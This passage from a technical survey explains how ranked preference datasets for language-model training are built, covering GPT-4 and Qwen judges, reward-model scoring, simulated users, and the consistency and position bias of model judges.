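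The spread of quality in the pool matters more than its size, at least for training on pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest of their 30 models, the trained model was substantially worse. The five largest and five smallest together worked about as well as all 30, with a third as many responses. Large models often write equally good answers, which leaves little contrast to learn from. A developer whose model already writes good answers might still want close competitors in the list, because only those show what separates a good answer from a slightly better one.

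### How UltraFeedback turns ratings into an order

GPT-4 rated one quality at a time. For each quality, it received the prompt, all four responses and a description of what each rating from 1 to 5 means. It gave a reason with every rating. For example, when the model Falcon-40B was asked about the best time to take vitamin D, it suggested the morning or afternoon. GPT-4 rated this answer 3 for instruction following because it lacked detail. Rating four responses on four qualities produced 16 ratings per prompt, or just over a million in the whole dataset.

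To get a single score, Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings of each response. The egg responses from earlier might have received these (invented) ratings:

| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six to seven minutes, with a tip | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 2. "About six minutes" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 |
| 3. The same time after a history of breakfast | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
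| 4. Twelve minutes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |

Sorting by the average puts response 1 first and response 4 last, with responses 2 and 3 tied between them. Of the tied responses, response 2 follows the instruction better and response 3 is more helpful. UltraFeedback stores the separate ratings, so a researcher who cares most about helpfulness can rank response 3 above response 2.

Averaging the four ratings makes ties less common because it allows 17 different scores instead of five. If GPT-4 used all ratings equally often and independently, about 52% of the sets of four responses would have no ties, compared with 19% for a single rating from 1 to 5. About 10% of pairs would still be tied. In practice, ratings of the four qualities tend to rise and fall together, which produces more ties. Ties probably account for most of the 11% of UltraFeedback's possible pairs that are missing from the RLHFlow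 mixture.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with a single student about 60% of the time, and two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.40 and 0.34. On this sample, GPT-4 predicted a student's judgment about as well as another student did, though neither predicted it very well.

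### Ranking together or rating alone

GPT-4 ranked the responses in Nectar directly. Each ranking of seven responses implies 21 pairs, so 183,000 rankings yield the 3.8 million comparisons that The Decoder reports.

GPT-4 tended to favor the responses that came first in the request. Nectar's makers reduced this bias by having the model compare the responses two at a time, in a random order, before it wrote the full ranking. A fixed order would always favor the same positions.

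The designs differ in what the judge reads in one request, which affects the resulting lists in several ways.

| | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in one request | All seven | All four | One |
| Output | An order | Four whole-number ratings, one per response | One fractional score |
| Ties | None in a strict ranking | Common | Rare |
| Can presentation order affect the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
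| To add another response later | Rank the set again | Rate the set again | Score only the new response |

Giving the judge all four responses together lets it apply one standard to them and detect small differences. As with human annotators, this also reduces the amount of text to read, because the judge processes the prompt and instructions once instead of four times.

Cui and colleagues found some evidence that rating responses together works better. Besides the four ratings, they collected an overall score for each response in a separate request. They trained one reward model on the averaged ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same human data to both. On three tests of human preferences, the two models were within one percentage point of each other. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on averaged ratings predicted 65.2% of choices correctly, compared with 62.0%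 for the other.

WebGPT is the most informative of the four because neither model had trained on data from that source. However, the two sets of scores differed both in whether GPT-4 saw the responses together and in whether it rated separate qualities, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Cui and colleagues still recommend doing both.

Rating each response separately has become more attractive as lists have grown. Putting 24 responses of UltraFeedback's average length (305 tokens) in one request would take about 7,500 tokens, and the judge would have to keep track of all 24. Using a single judge model with fixed settings also largely avoids the problem of some annotators being stricter than others. The main difficulty with separate ratings is that many good responses receive the same whole-number score.

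### Scores between the whole numbers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Just before the judge writes its rating, these probabilities show how strongly it leans toward each number. Melikidze and colleagues use them to calculate a fractional score, a method Apertus adopted. If $p_k$ is the probability of the rating $k$, after rescaling so that the five probabilities add up to 1, the score is

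$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Suppose the judge rates two responses for helpfulness with these probabilities:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.54 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 5 | 4.76 |

The score for A is 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.60, or 4.54. Both responses would get a 5 if the judge gave only its most likely rating, but the fractional scores put B ahead. Each response's final score is its average over the four qualities. If A scored 4.90, 4.80 and 4.96 on the other three, its final score would be 4.80. Two responses tie only if their averages match exactly, which almost never happens unless the judge puts all its probability on one rating for each quality.

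Melikidze and colleagues tested four ways of getting ratings from the judge on 60,829 pairs in which one response was already marked as preferred.

| Method | Preferred response scored higher | Ties | Unreadable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Written whole number | 75.4% | 14.7% | 275 |
| Token probabilities after written reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 120 |
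| Written whole number after written reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 20,181 |

Reasoning before rating made the results slightly worse. For 88% of the prompts, the judge put all its probability on a single rating for every quality of both responses after writing out its reasons, so the fractional scores became whole numbers again. Reasoning also made judging about 15 times slower. UltraFeedback required GPT-4 to give reasons, but these results suggest that doing so may not be worth the extra time, at least with Qwen3-235B.

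The fractional scores eliminated ties, but the table doesn't show that they broke them well. With whole-number scores, the preferred response won 75.4% of pairs and lost about 10%. With fractional scores, it won 76.7% and lost 23.3%. If the other pairs came out the same way under both methods, nearly all the former ties became losses for the preferred response. Breaking the ties at random would have raised its win rate from 75.4% to about 83%. The researchers may have counted ties differently, which would make the comparison less odd.

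Results on other tests are more favorable. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the test Nvidia's team considered outdated, fractional scores raised the judge's average from 0.698 to 0.744. The largest reported gain was on questions with several similar answers. On another benchmark, agreement with people's choices rose from 60.4% to 62.7%, but the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.67. The method is probably an improvement, but a difference of a few hundredths of a point between two responses may not mean anything.

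### Inside the Apertus pool

The Apertus team released every scored response as well as the pairs it used for training. The 24 models range from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters and include 12 from the Qwen family. Each model answered each of the 259,922 prompts once, with at most 4,096 tokens and without a separate reasoning stage. A model returned nothing in 1,969 cases and the scoring failed in another 251, which leaves 6,235,908 scored responses out of a possible 6,238,128. Some prompts appear more than once in the source, each time with new responses, so the number of different prompts is somewhat below 259,922.

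The judge scored each response in four requests, one per quality, for a total of about 25 million requests. Xu and colleagues limited its output to one token, a digit from 1 to 5. This prevented the formatting errors that had spoiled thousands of ratings in the tests with reasoning.

A set of 24 responses contains 276 pairs, so the whole pool contains about 72 million. Xu and colleagues used one pair per prompt, matching the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They removed overly long examples and prompts that overlapped with their tests, which left 245,898 pairs. The filters removed 12% to 19% of the prompts from the two sources with the most precise instructions and under 5% from most others. The total of 6,235,908 responses includes those the filters removed, so anyone who ranks the whole pool should check for overlap with their own tests.

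Nearly all the released pairs are easy. The average winner scored 4.90 and the average loser 1.13, and in 93% of pairs the two were at least three points apart. Three small models (EuroLLM-1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Ministral-3-3B) supplied 73% of the losers. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to avoid the traits of those three models, which is the kind of shortcut Cui and colleagues had tried to prevent.

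Ordering the best responses is much harder. About 87% of the winners scored 4.9 or more, and half scored at least 4.998. Several of the 24 models averaged above 4.5, so many prompts probably have several responses just below 5, separated by hundredths or thousandths of a point. Researchers who want rankings from this pool could treat small gaps as ties, much as PRISM's researchers did with slider scores. They would have to test how large a gap is meaningful, since Xu and colleagues needed only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

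The judge was also one of the 24 models. Its responses won 21.6% of the sets, more than any other model's, and Qwen models together won 76%. Another Qwen model had a slightly higher average score (4.69 against 4.65) but won only 16.2%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the judge favored its own writing. The judge is very capable, though, so a high share of wins alone isn't evidence of bias.

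### Four qualities that are nearly one

In the Apertus pool, the scores for any two of the four qualities correlate at between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. If all the correlations were 0.88, a single underlying score would account for about 91% of the variation in the four. The four scores are therefore close to repeated measurements of one general judgment of quality. A researcher studying trade-offs between truthfulness and helpfulness would find fewer conflicts than they might expect from four separate scores.

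Part of this overlap comes from the judge's instructions. The truthfulness scale penalizes false statements, the honesty scale gives its lowest rating to a confident wrong answer, and the helpfulness scale gives its lowest ratings to incorrect answers. Advice to boil an egg for twelve minutes would therefore lose points on three of the four scales for the same mistake.

The wide range of models also pushes the correlations up. A very weak model tends to score badly on everything and a strong one well on everything, even if the qualities are only weakly related within a single model's responses. Xu and colleagues tested for this on the ActiveUltraFeedback data. They subtracted the average for the prompt and the average for the model from each score, then added back the overall average, to remove the effects of difficult prompts and strong models. The correlations fell from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75.

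Xu and colleagues conclude that scoring one quality instead of four is a safe simplification. That is probably true for picking the best and worst of a varied set, but it is less clear for ordering the responses in between. If the adjusted scores were normally distributed, two qualities with a correlation of 0.70 would put a random pair of responses in the same order only about 75% of the time. The real scores bunch near the ends of the scale, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the choice of quality would change many positions in a full ranking.

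Tests with known answers support the simplification. The researchers had the judge score responses on one quality at a time, using three benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better response. Helpfulness alone averaged 77.5%, 76.1% and 79.3%, and truthfulness alone averaged 76.0%, 75.9% and 81.6%. No single quality was clearly the best. However, the better response in these benchmarks is often better because it is correct, and most of the scales reward correctness.

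### What the pool was used for

In the main comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, pairing the best response with the worst improved the trained language model by 11.1 points, far more than random pairs but less than three other methods. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as showing that best-against-worst pairing is the strongest way to choose pairs. One of the three methods that did better needed no judge. It always took a large Qwen model's response as the winner and a small one's as the loser, and it improved the language model by 13.7 points. But a reward model trained on its pairs improved by only 10.0 points, compared with 31.8 for best-against-worst pairs.

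The other two methods, designed by Melikidze and colleagues, use a reward model to predict which two responses are far apart and have the judge score only those. Their pairs produced gains of 12.0 and 12.7 points. To test such methods quickly, the researchers had all 30 responses to every prompt scored in advance, and the resulting lists are some of the longest available publicly.

The Apertus team used its pairs to train only the larger of its two released models, which has 70 billion parameters. In an experiment with that model, DPO on the pairs raised its average test score from 54.0 to 56.1 and its response length from 253 to 501 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team used on-policy data instead. The model wrote 12 new responses to each prompt during training, a judge scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair. The larger model's training ended with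 a similar stage that used eight responses per prompt. These sets contain responses of similar quality from a single model, which the public pool lacks.

### Costs and terms of use

Researchers mostly report the resources they used as computing time. Melikidze and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) for all their experiments, including failed ones, not just for the dataset. To build the lists, they used roughly as much computing to generate the responses as to judge them.

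Apertus gives a better idea of how much compute judging alone takes. While the smaller model was training, eight machines with four GPUs each scored about 2.9 million of its responses in less than 12 hours, or under 400 GPU-hours. The judge, a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored only helpfulness. It matched or beat Qwen3-235B on all three benchmarks.

The terms set by a judge model's developer can restrict how others use a dataset. Stanford AIMS Lab lists UltraFeedback under the permissive MIT license, whereas the model card for the chatbot *Starling LM 7B alpha* (Zhu, 2023) limits the chatbot's dataset to non-commercial use and refers to OpenAI's terms for generated data. Those terms forbid using output from OpenAI's models to develop competing models. UltraFeedback's ratings also come from GPT-4, so the terms may restrict how companies use it despite the MIT license. Apertus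 avoided OpenAI's models and published its data under permissive licenses.

Because the Apertus pool includes the responses, other researchers can rescore them as judges improve. Rescoring all 6.2 million for helpfulness with the newer judge would take around 800 GPU-hours at the speed of the training run, or somewhat more because the stored responses can be longer.

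## Rankings computed with reward models

Researchers who develop methods for training on rankings often need thousands of ranked lists but have no budget for annotators. They usually sample K responses to each prompt, score each one with a reward model that someone else trained, and sort the responses by score.

A reward model scores each response separately and outputs only a number, so nobody has to extract a rating from written text, and the order of the responses can't affect their scores. A model with 8 billion parameters, which fits on one graphics processor, is enough. *LiPO* (Khalman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of training on ranked lists, mentions reward models alongside AI feedback as a way to rank several responses. Tang and Feng point out that many academic studies already score several responses per prompt with a reward model but keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring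 ones. These studies could have kept full rankings without extra computation.

### How the lists depend on pairs

The reward models were usually trained on pairs. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective is still based on the Bradley–Terry model, which only requires a reward model to order pairs correctly. Such a model can reasonably be used to sort responses, because sorting depends only on the differences between scores for one prompt, which the training determines.

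When a reward model ranks responses, nobody judges the resulting list. A ranking of five responses implies ten pairwise preferences, and the model predicts each one from earlier judgments, mostly of other responses to other prompts. Sorted scores also can't form a cycle, so the list looks consistent even if the original judgments were not. If some annotators liked short answers and others liked detailed ones, the reward model would still produce a single order, possibly one that none of them would have chosen.

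Two of the three constructions below use a model from the series introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, by having people guide judge models that did most of the labeling. When one of these reward models scores a list, it therefore applies earlier human and AI judgments to new responses. This helps developers who want on-policy data, but even a long list adds no new human judgments.

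| | Zhou and colleagues | Tang and Feng | Haldar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 161,000 | About 64,000 | 4,000, of which 2,279 kept |
| Responses per prompt | Eight | Five | Five |
| Source of responses | Six from one model, two from a human comparison | The model to be trained | Four models, one of them used twice |
| Reward model | DeBERTa | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
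| Final record | Eight scores between 0 and 1 | Best response or top two | Full ranking without ties |
| Minimum gap between scores | None | None | 0.5 |

### Six new responses for each human pair

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, introduced a training method called Direct Ranking Preference Optimization. They needed longer lists than HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, could provide, so they extended each pair in four steps:

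1. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on HH-RLHF.
2. The model wrote six responses to each prompt.
3. They added the two responses that a person had originally compared.
4. They scored all eight with a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, which had also learned from HH-RLHF.

They then converted the scores into numbers between 0 and 1, using a formula from Khalman and colleagues:

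$$s_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \sigma\big(r(x,y_j) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that response $j$ beats response $l$, so $s_j$ is the chance that response $j$ beats a response drawn at random from the list. The sum includes a comparison of response $j$ with itself, which contributes one half. For the egg responses, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the formula gives 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23.

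The conversion keeps the order of the responses and some information about how far apart their scores are, but it removes information about how good the responses are overall. Every list averages 0.5, whether its responses are all excellent or all terrible.

A ranking of eight responses implies 28 pairs, so 161,000 human comparisons become about 4.5 million pairs. If the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, the new ranking reverses the only direct human judgment in the list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may differ from human evaluators in subtle ways. They also used a reward model, alongside GPT-4, to evaluate the trained models, and a reward model's mistakes are hard to notice when it both labels the data and evaluates the result.

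### Five responses from the model in training

Tang and Feng kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its responses and GPT-4 ratings. The model they planned to train generated five different responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored them. The roughly 64,000 prompts produce some 320,000 responses per model. They trained three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

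The researchers then shortened each ranking to the format they wanted to test. For best-of-five choices they kept only which response ranked first, and for top-2 rankings they kept the order of the first two. In both cases they kept the other responses as unranked alternatives. For ordinary DPO they paired the best response with the worst.

Five responses can be ranked in 120 possible orders. Choosing the best one leaves 24 possible orders, and ranking the top two leaves six. Identifying the best and worst also leaves six, so a best-and-worst label is as informative as a top-2 ranking if the record includes the three responses in between, which a normal DPO file omits.

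Since the responses in each set come from one model, they are on-policy but probably similar in quality. Tang and Feng set no minimum gap between scores, so a response can rank first by a tiny margin.

### Five generators of different ability

For *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) wanted lists with obvious differences between ranks. They sampled 4,000 of UltraFeedback's prompts, leaving out those from TruthfulQA because researchers often use it as a test, and collected responses from five generators, two of which are the same Qwen model at different temperatures. They scored the responses with the Skywork model that Tang and Feng used.

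For 3,854 prompts, all five responses were complete. The table shows how each generator did on these prompts before the researchers filtered the lists.

| Generator | Temperature | Average score | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 18.67 | 2.31 | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 17.58 | 2.55 | 22% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 17.32 | 2.68 | 28% | 9% |
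| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 16.74 | 2.82 | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 4.02 | 4.64 | 2% | 80% |

The smallest model's average rank of 4.64 out of 5 means that it scored below about 91% of the responses it was compared with. Four of the ten pairs in every list include this model's response, usually as the worse one. As with the small models in the Apertus pool, a model trained on these lists could learn to avoid one generator's style.

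The other four generators have average scores within two points of each other, and each ranked first on many prompts. It is therefore hard to predict a response's rank from which of the four wrote it, so a model has to learn from the response itself.

### What a minimum gap removes

Haldar and colleagues kept a list only if every response scored at least 0.5 points above the next one. This filter removed 1,575 of the 3,854 complete lists, or 41%. Including the 146 prompts that lacked a complete set, they lost 43% of the original 4,000 prompts.

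Exact ties account for 444 of the discarded lists, a surprisingly high number for scores that aren't limited to whole numbers. The researchers attribute the ties to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, it can only represent multiples of one eighth, so scores of 18.02 and 17.97 would both become 18.

Four invented lists show how the filter works. The last column gives the Plackett–Luce probability of the exact order shown, assuming the reward model's scores are correct.

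| List | Scores | Smallest gap | Result | Probability of this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 19.5, 14, 11, 2.5 | 3 | Kept | 94% |
| B | 18, 17.75, 12, 9, 3 | 0.25 | Discarded | 53% |
| C | 15.5, 15, 14.5, 14, 13.5 | 0.5 | Kept | 6% |
| D | 19, 19, 18.5, 17, 4 | 0 | Discarded | 17% |

The filter discards all ten pairs in List B because one is doubtful, yet it keeps List C, whose order is much less certain. List C has four consecutive gaps of 0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means that the higher-scoring response is preferred only 62% of the time. Passing the filter therefore doesn't guarantee what the researchers call high confidence.

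Lists like C are rare, however, because five closely bunched scores will seldom be so evenly spaced. If the scores fall at random within a band $L$ points wide, the chance that all four gaps are at least 0.5 is

$$\left(1 - \frac{4 \times 0.5}{L}\right)^5$$

This comes to 77% for a band of 40 points, 59% for 20 points, 33% for 10 and 8% for 5, so the filter mostly keeps lists whose responses differ widely in quality. Even before filtering, the median difference between the best and worst response was 17.93 points. Five responses from a single model would probably have closer scores, so the same rule could remove most of a dataset like Tang and Feng's.

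The filter also changes the mix of prompts.

| Source of prompts | Sampled | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 1,200 | 517 | 43% |
| Evol-Instruct | 900 | 530 | 59% |
| ShareGPT | 700 | 414 | 59% |
| UltraChat | 700 | 475 | 68% |
| FalseQA | 500 | 343 | 69% |

FLAN consists of traditional language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. Several models may give the same short answer to such a task, and identical answers get identical scores. FLAN made up 30% of the sampled prompts but only 23% of the final data.

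Filtering reduces noise, but it also removes some of the fine distinctions a model may need later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if all rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach a model about refusals or formatting but not about subtle truthfulness. Haldar and colleagues filtered their test lists in the same way, so their ranking results don't show how well the trained models order responses of similar quality.

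A less wasteful rule would drop one of the two close responses in list B and keep a ranking of four, or record the two as tied. The waste is greater for longer lists, because every extra response adds another gap that could be too small. If scores were spread at random over 20 points, only about 21% of lists of eight would pass the 0.5-point rule, compared with 59% of lists of five.

### Reward models as simulated users

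The methods so far produce one ranking per candidate set, as if everyone had the same preferences. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses several reward models to produce many rankings of the same responses. It is intended as a testbed for personalization, in which a language model adapts its answers to an individual user.

One group of researchers took 10,402 prompts from existing datasets, 78% of them from HH-RLHF, and collected eight responses to each from models that were among the best at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ten reward models then scored every response, producing about 832,000 scores.

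Unlike Haldar and colleagues, they tried to avoid obvious differences in quality between answers. They expected reward models to rank a good answer and a bad one the same way, but to rank several good answers differently. Each of the ten models can therefore stand in for a user with their own ranking. The models are not all independent, though, since three come from OpenAssistant, including the DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues used, and another three come from a single developer.

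To create more users, Zollo and colleagues mixed the reward models. A simulated user $i$ has a weight $w_b^i$ for each reward model $b$, and the weights add up to 1. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i\, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

A mixture can produce a ranking that none of its reward models produces on its own. The next table shows an invented example with two reward models and three responses.

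| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |
| User with 90% model 1, 10% model 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| User with 60% model 1, 40% model 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | B, A, C |

The 60/40 user ranks B first because neither model gives it a low score. The formula adds the models' scores directly, so the ranking depends on the models' scales as well as the weights. If model 1 gave 30, 20 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0, its own ranking would stay the same, but the 60/40 user would rank A first.

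The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how evenly the weight is spread. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. When α is large, every user is close to the average of all ten models, so their preferences are similar. Zollo and colleagues mostly set α to 0.05 and found that at 0.01 users clustered tightly around the original reward models.

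Researchers still use this method. *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalized reward models, simulated 100 users with α set to 0.001 to make their preferences differ more strongly. At this setting, almost every user is practically a copy of a single one of the reward models, so the 100 users have only about ten distinct sets of preferences.

### Do the simulated users resemble people?

The simulated users differ from one another. In groups of 1,000, a single response won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were someone's favorite. Zollo and colleagues compared this with a common alternative, giving one reward model descriptions of 500 different people, and found that one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. The mixtures are much more varied than these personas, but this doesn't show that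 they vary in the same ways as people.

To compare the simulated users with real people, the researchers asked the simulated users multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset based on US opinion surveys. They measured how closely the distribution of answers matched that of the public, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also matched 59 of 60 demographic groups better than those models did.

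This is weak evidence about rankings. The margins were often small, such as 0.832 against 0.817 for white respondents, where the next-best model was ada, one of OpenAI's smallest early models. A group of simulated users can also match the overall distribution of answers without any of them resembling a real person. Choosing a short answer to a survey question is also a different task from ranking eight long responses to a request for advice. Zollo and colleagues don't claim their users are realistic. They compare the dataset to ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition benchmark that still helped researchers develop better methods.

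*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of PersonalLLM's reward models, treated as simulated users, with the five most active human annotators from OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts.

| | Eight simulated users | Five human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which anyone disagreed | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | 16% | 27% |
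| Agreement of individual users with the majority | 33% to 93% | 81% to 87% |

The simulated users disagreed more often, but strong disagreement was less common. Much of the difference may be due to one user who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, which alone would create disagreement on about two-thirds of all pairs. This user could be the "cost" model among PersonalLLM's ten models, since cost models normally give higher scores to more harmful responses and its sign may not have been reversed. The comparison is also limited because the two groups judged different kinds of text and a larger group is more likely to include at least one dissenter.

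Simulated users are perfectly consistent because a reward model with fixed settings gives the same response the same score every time. Dong, Hu and colleagues estimate that people's consistency is probably no higher than 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method that can learn a simulated user's preferences from a few rankings may therefore need more rankings from a real person.

A more direct test would have simulated users rank responses that real people have already ranked. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this with GPT-4o playing individual PRISM participants, and researchers could test mixtures of reward models the same way.

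### Fitting a mixture to real disagreement

PersonalLLM's weights are random, but researchers can also choose reward models and weights to match people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher, and the two shares should match in this way for every pair. They prove that a fairly small mixture can come close to this standard, since the number of reward models needed to keep the average squared error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

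However, even a mixture that meets the standard perfectly may give the wrong rankings. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would in a population where all six possible orders are equally common. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of a third of people in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many different mixtures can produce the same pairwise results, so researchers can't recover people's actual preferences from anonymous pairs, no matter how many they collect. Full rankings from people would distinguish these two populations.

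## Errors in model-made rankings and how to detect them

A judge model or reward model will rank any set of responses, even one that people couldn't rank reliably, and the resulting list looks equally certain at every position. To find errors, researchers repeat the judgments, vary the conditions and compare the results with people's rankings.

### Rankings that change from one run to the next

Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, built a multilingual dataset much as Nectar was built, but had GPT-4 rank each set of responses five times, each time with the responses in a new random order. Devine sampled up to 100 user prompts per language and had seven models answer them, which gave 2,762 prompts with seven complete responses. Some of the ranking requests failed or returned unreadable output, which left 2,714 prompts in 62 languages.

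Only 8.4% of the top responses came first all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom responses came last all five times. A response with a constant 61% chance of coming first would win five times in a row about 8.4% of the time. Guessing would give each response a 14% chance, so GPT-4 did much better than guessing, but a single ranking did not reliably predict which response it would pick next time.

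Devine measured the agreement among the five rankings of each set with Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(K^3 - K)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rankings and $K$ the number of responses. Each response's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If a judge ranks the four egg responses 1-2-3-4, then 1-3-2-4, then 2-1-3-4, the totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, so $S$ is 35 and $W$ is 0.78. Identical rankings give a $W$ of 1. Random rankings give $1/m$ on average, so with five rankings a $W$ of 0.2 means no agreement beyond chance.

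For each prompt, Devine used the responses with the best and worst combined ranks over the five runs as the winner and loser of a training pair. Devine then trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on either all the pairs or only those from the prompts with the highest W. The table shows their scores on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4 Turbo, and on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test.

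| Training prompts | Number | MT-Bench, six languages (out of 10) | Belebele, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |

Training on the most consistent half of the data gave the best chat scores. It also beat training on a random half in every language, so the gain didn't come just from using less data. But the improvement over the full dataset was only 0.2 points, and the Belebele scores fell and then rose again as the data shrank, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affected the results.

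Devine attributes the unstable rankings to some responses being almost equivalent, such as "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". If so, a consistency filter works much like a minimum gap between reward-model scores and has the same drawback of removing close comparisons. The filter also changes the mix of languages in the data. The most consistent quarter included 39 of 86 Vietnamese prompts but only 16 of 97 English ones, probably because the seven models differed more in how well they wrote Vietnamese.

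Newer judges can also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on MT-Bench, and the most reliable, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency depends heavily on the temperature setting. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

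Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges rate each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%, but Qwen's ratings were closer to human ratings. On mathematics, Llama's ratings barely correlated with human ratings (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's).

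A useful consistency test has to change something that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as the order of the responses. Devine ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, so much of the variation in its rankings probably came from shuffling that order.

### The effect of presentation order

A language model judge may rank the same responses differently when they appear in a different order, because how it processes each response depends on the text before it. This is called position bias.

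Researchers can measure a judge's position bias on pairs by showing it every pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the first response. An unbiased judge would pick the first response 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues ran this test in spring 2026 with 21 judges on comparisons from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
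| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

The two most biased judges were also among the most repeatable, with test-retest reliability above 0.95. Small and cheap models tended to be more biased, but GPT-5.4 was more biased than several older models, so a judge's general ability does not reliably predict how biased it is.

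A small average position bias can also hide opposite biases on different questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly favored the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to an even split. But it showed a statistically significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions when each was analyzed separately.

Position bias also affects rankings of lists, to very different degrees. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five responses. Without bias, a response in any position would come first 20% of the time, and the observed rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found a much larger effect when Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters ranked texts by how funny or persuasive they were. Depending on the task, the first text shown came last in 4% to 72.5% of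 the rankings. Nectar's makers had seen GPT-4 favor the responses at the start, so developers can't assume the bias always runs in the same direction.

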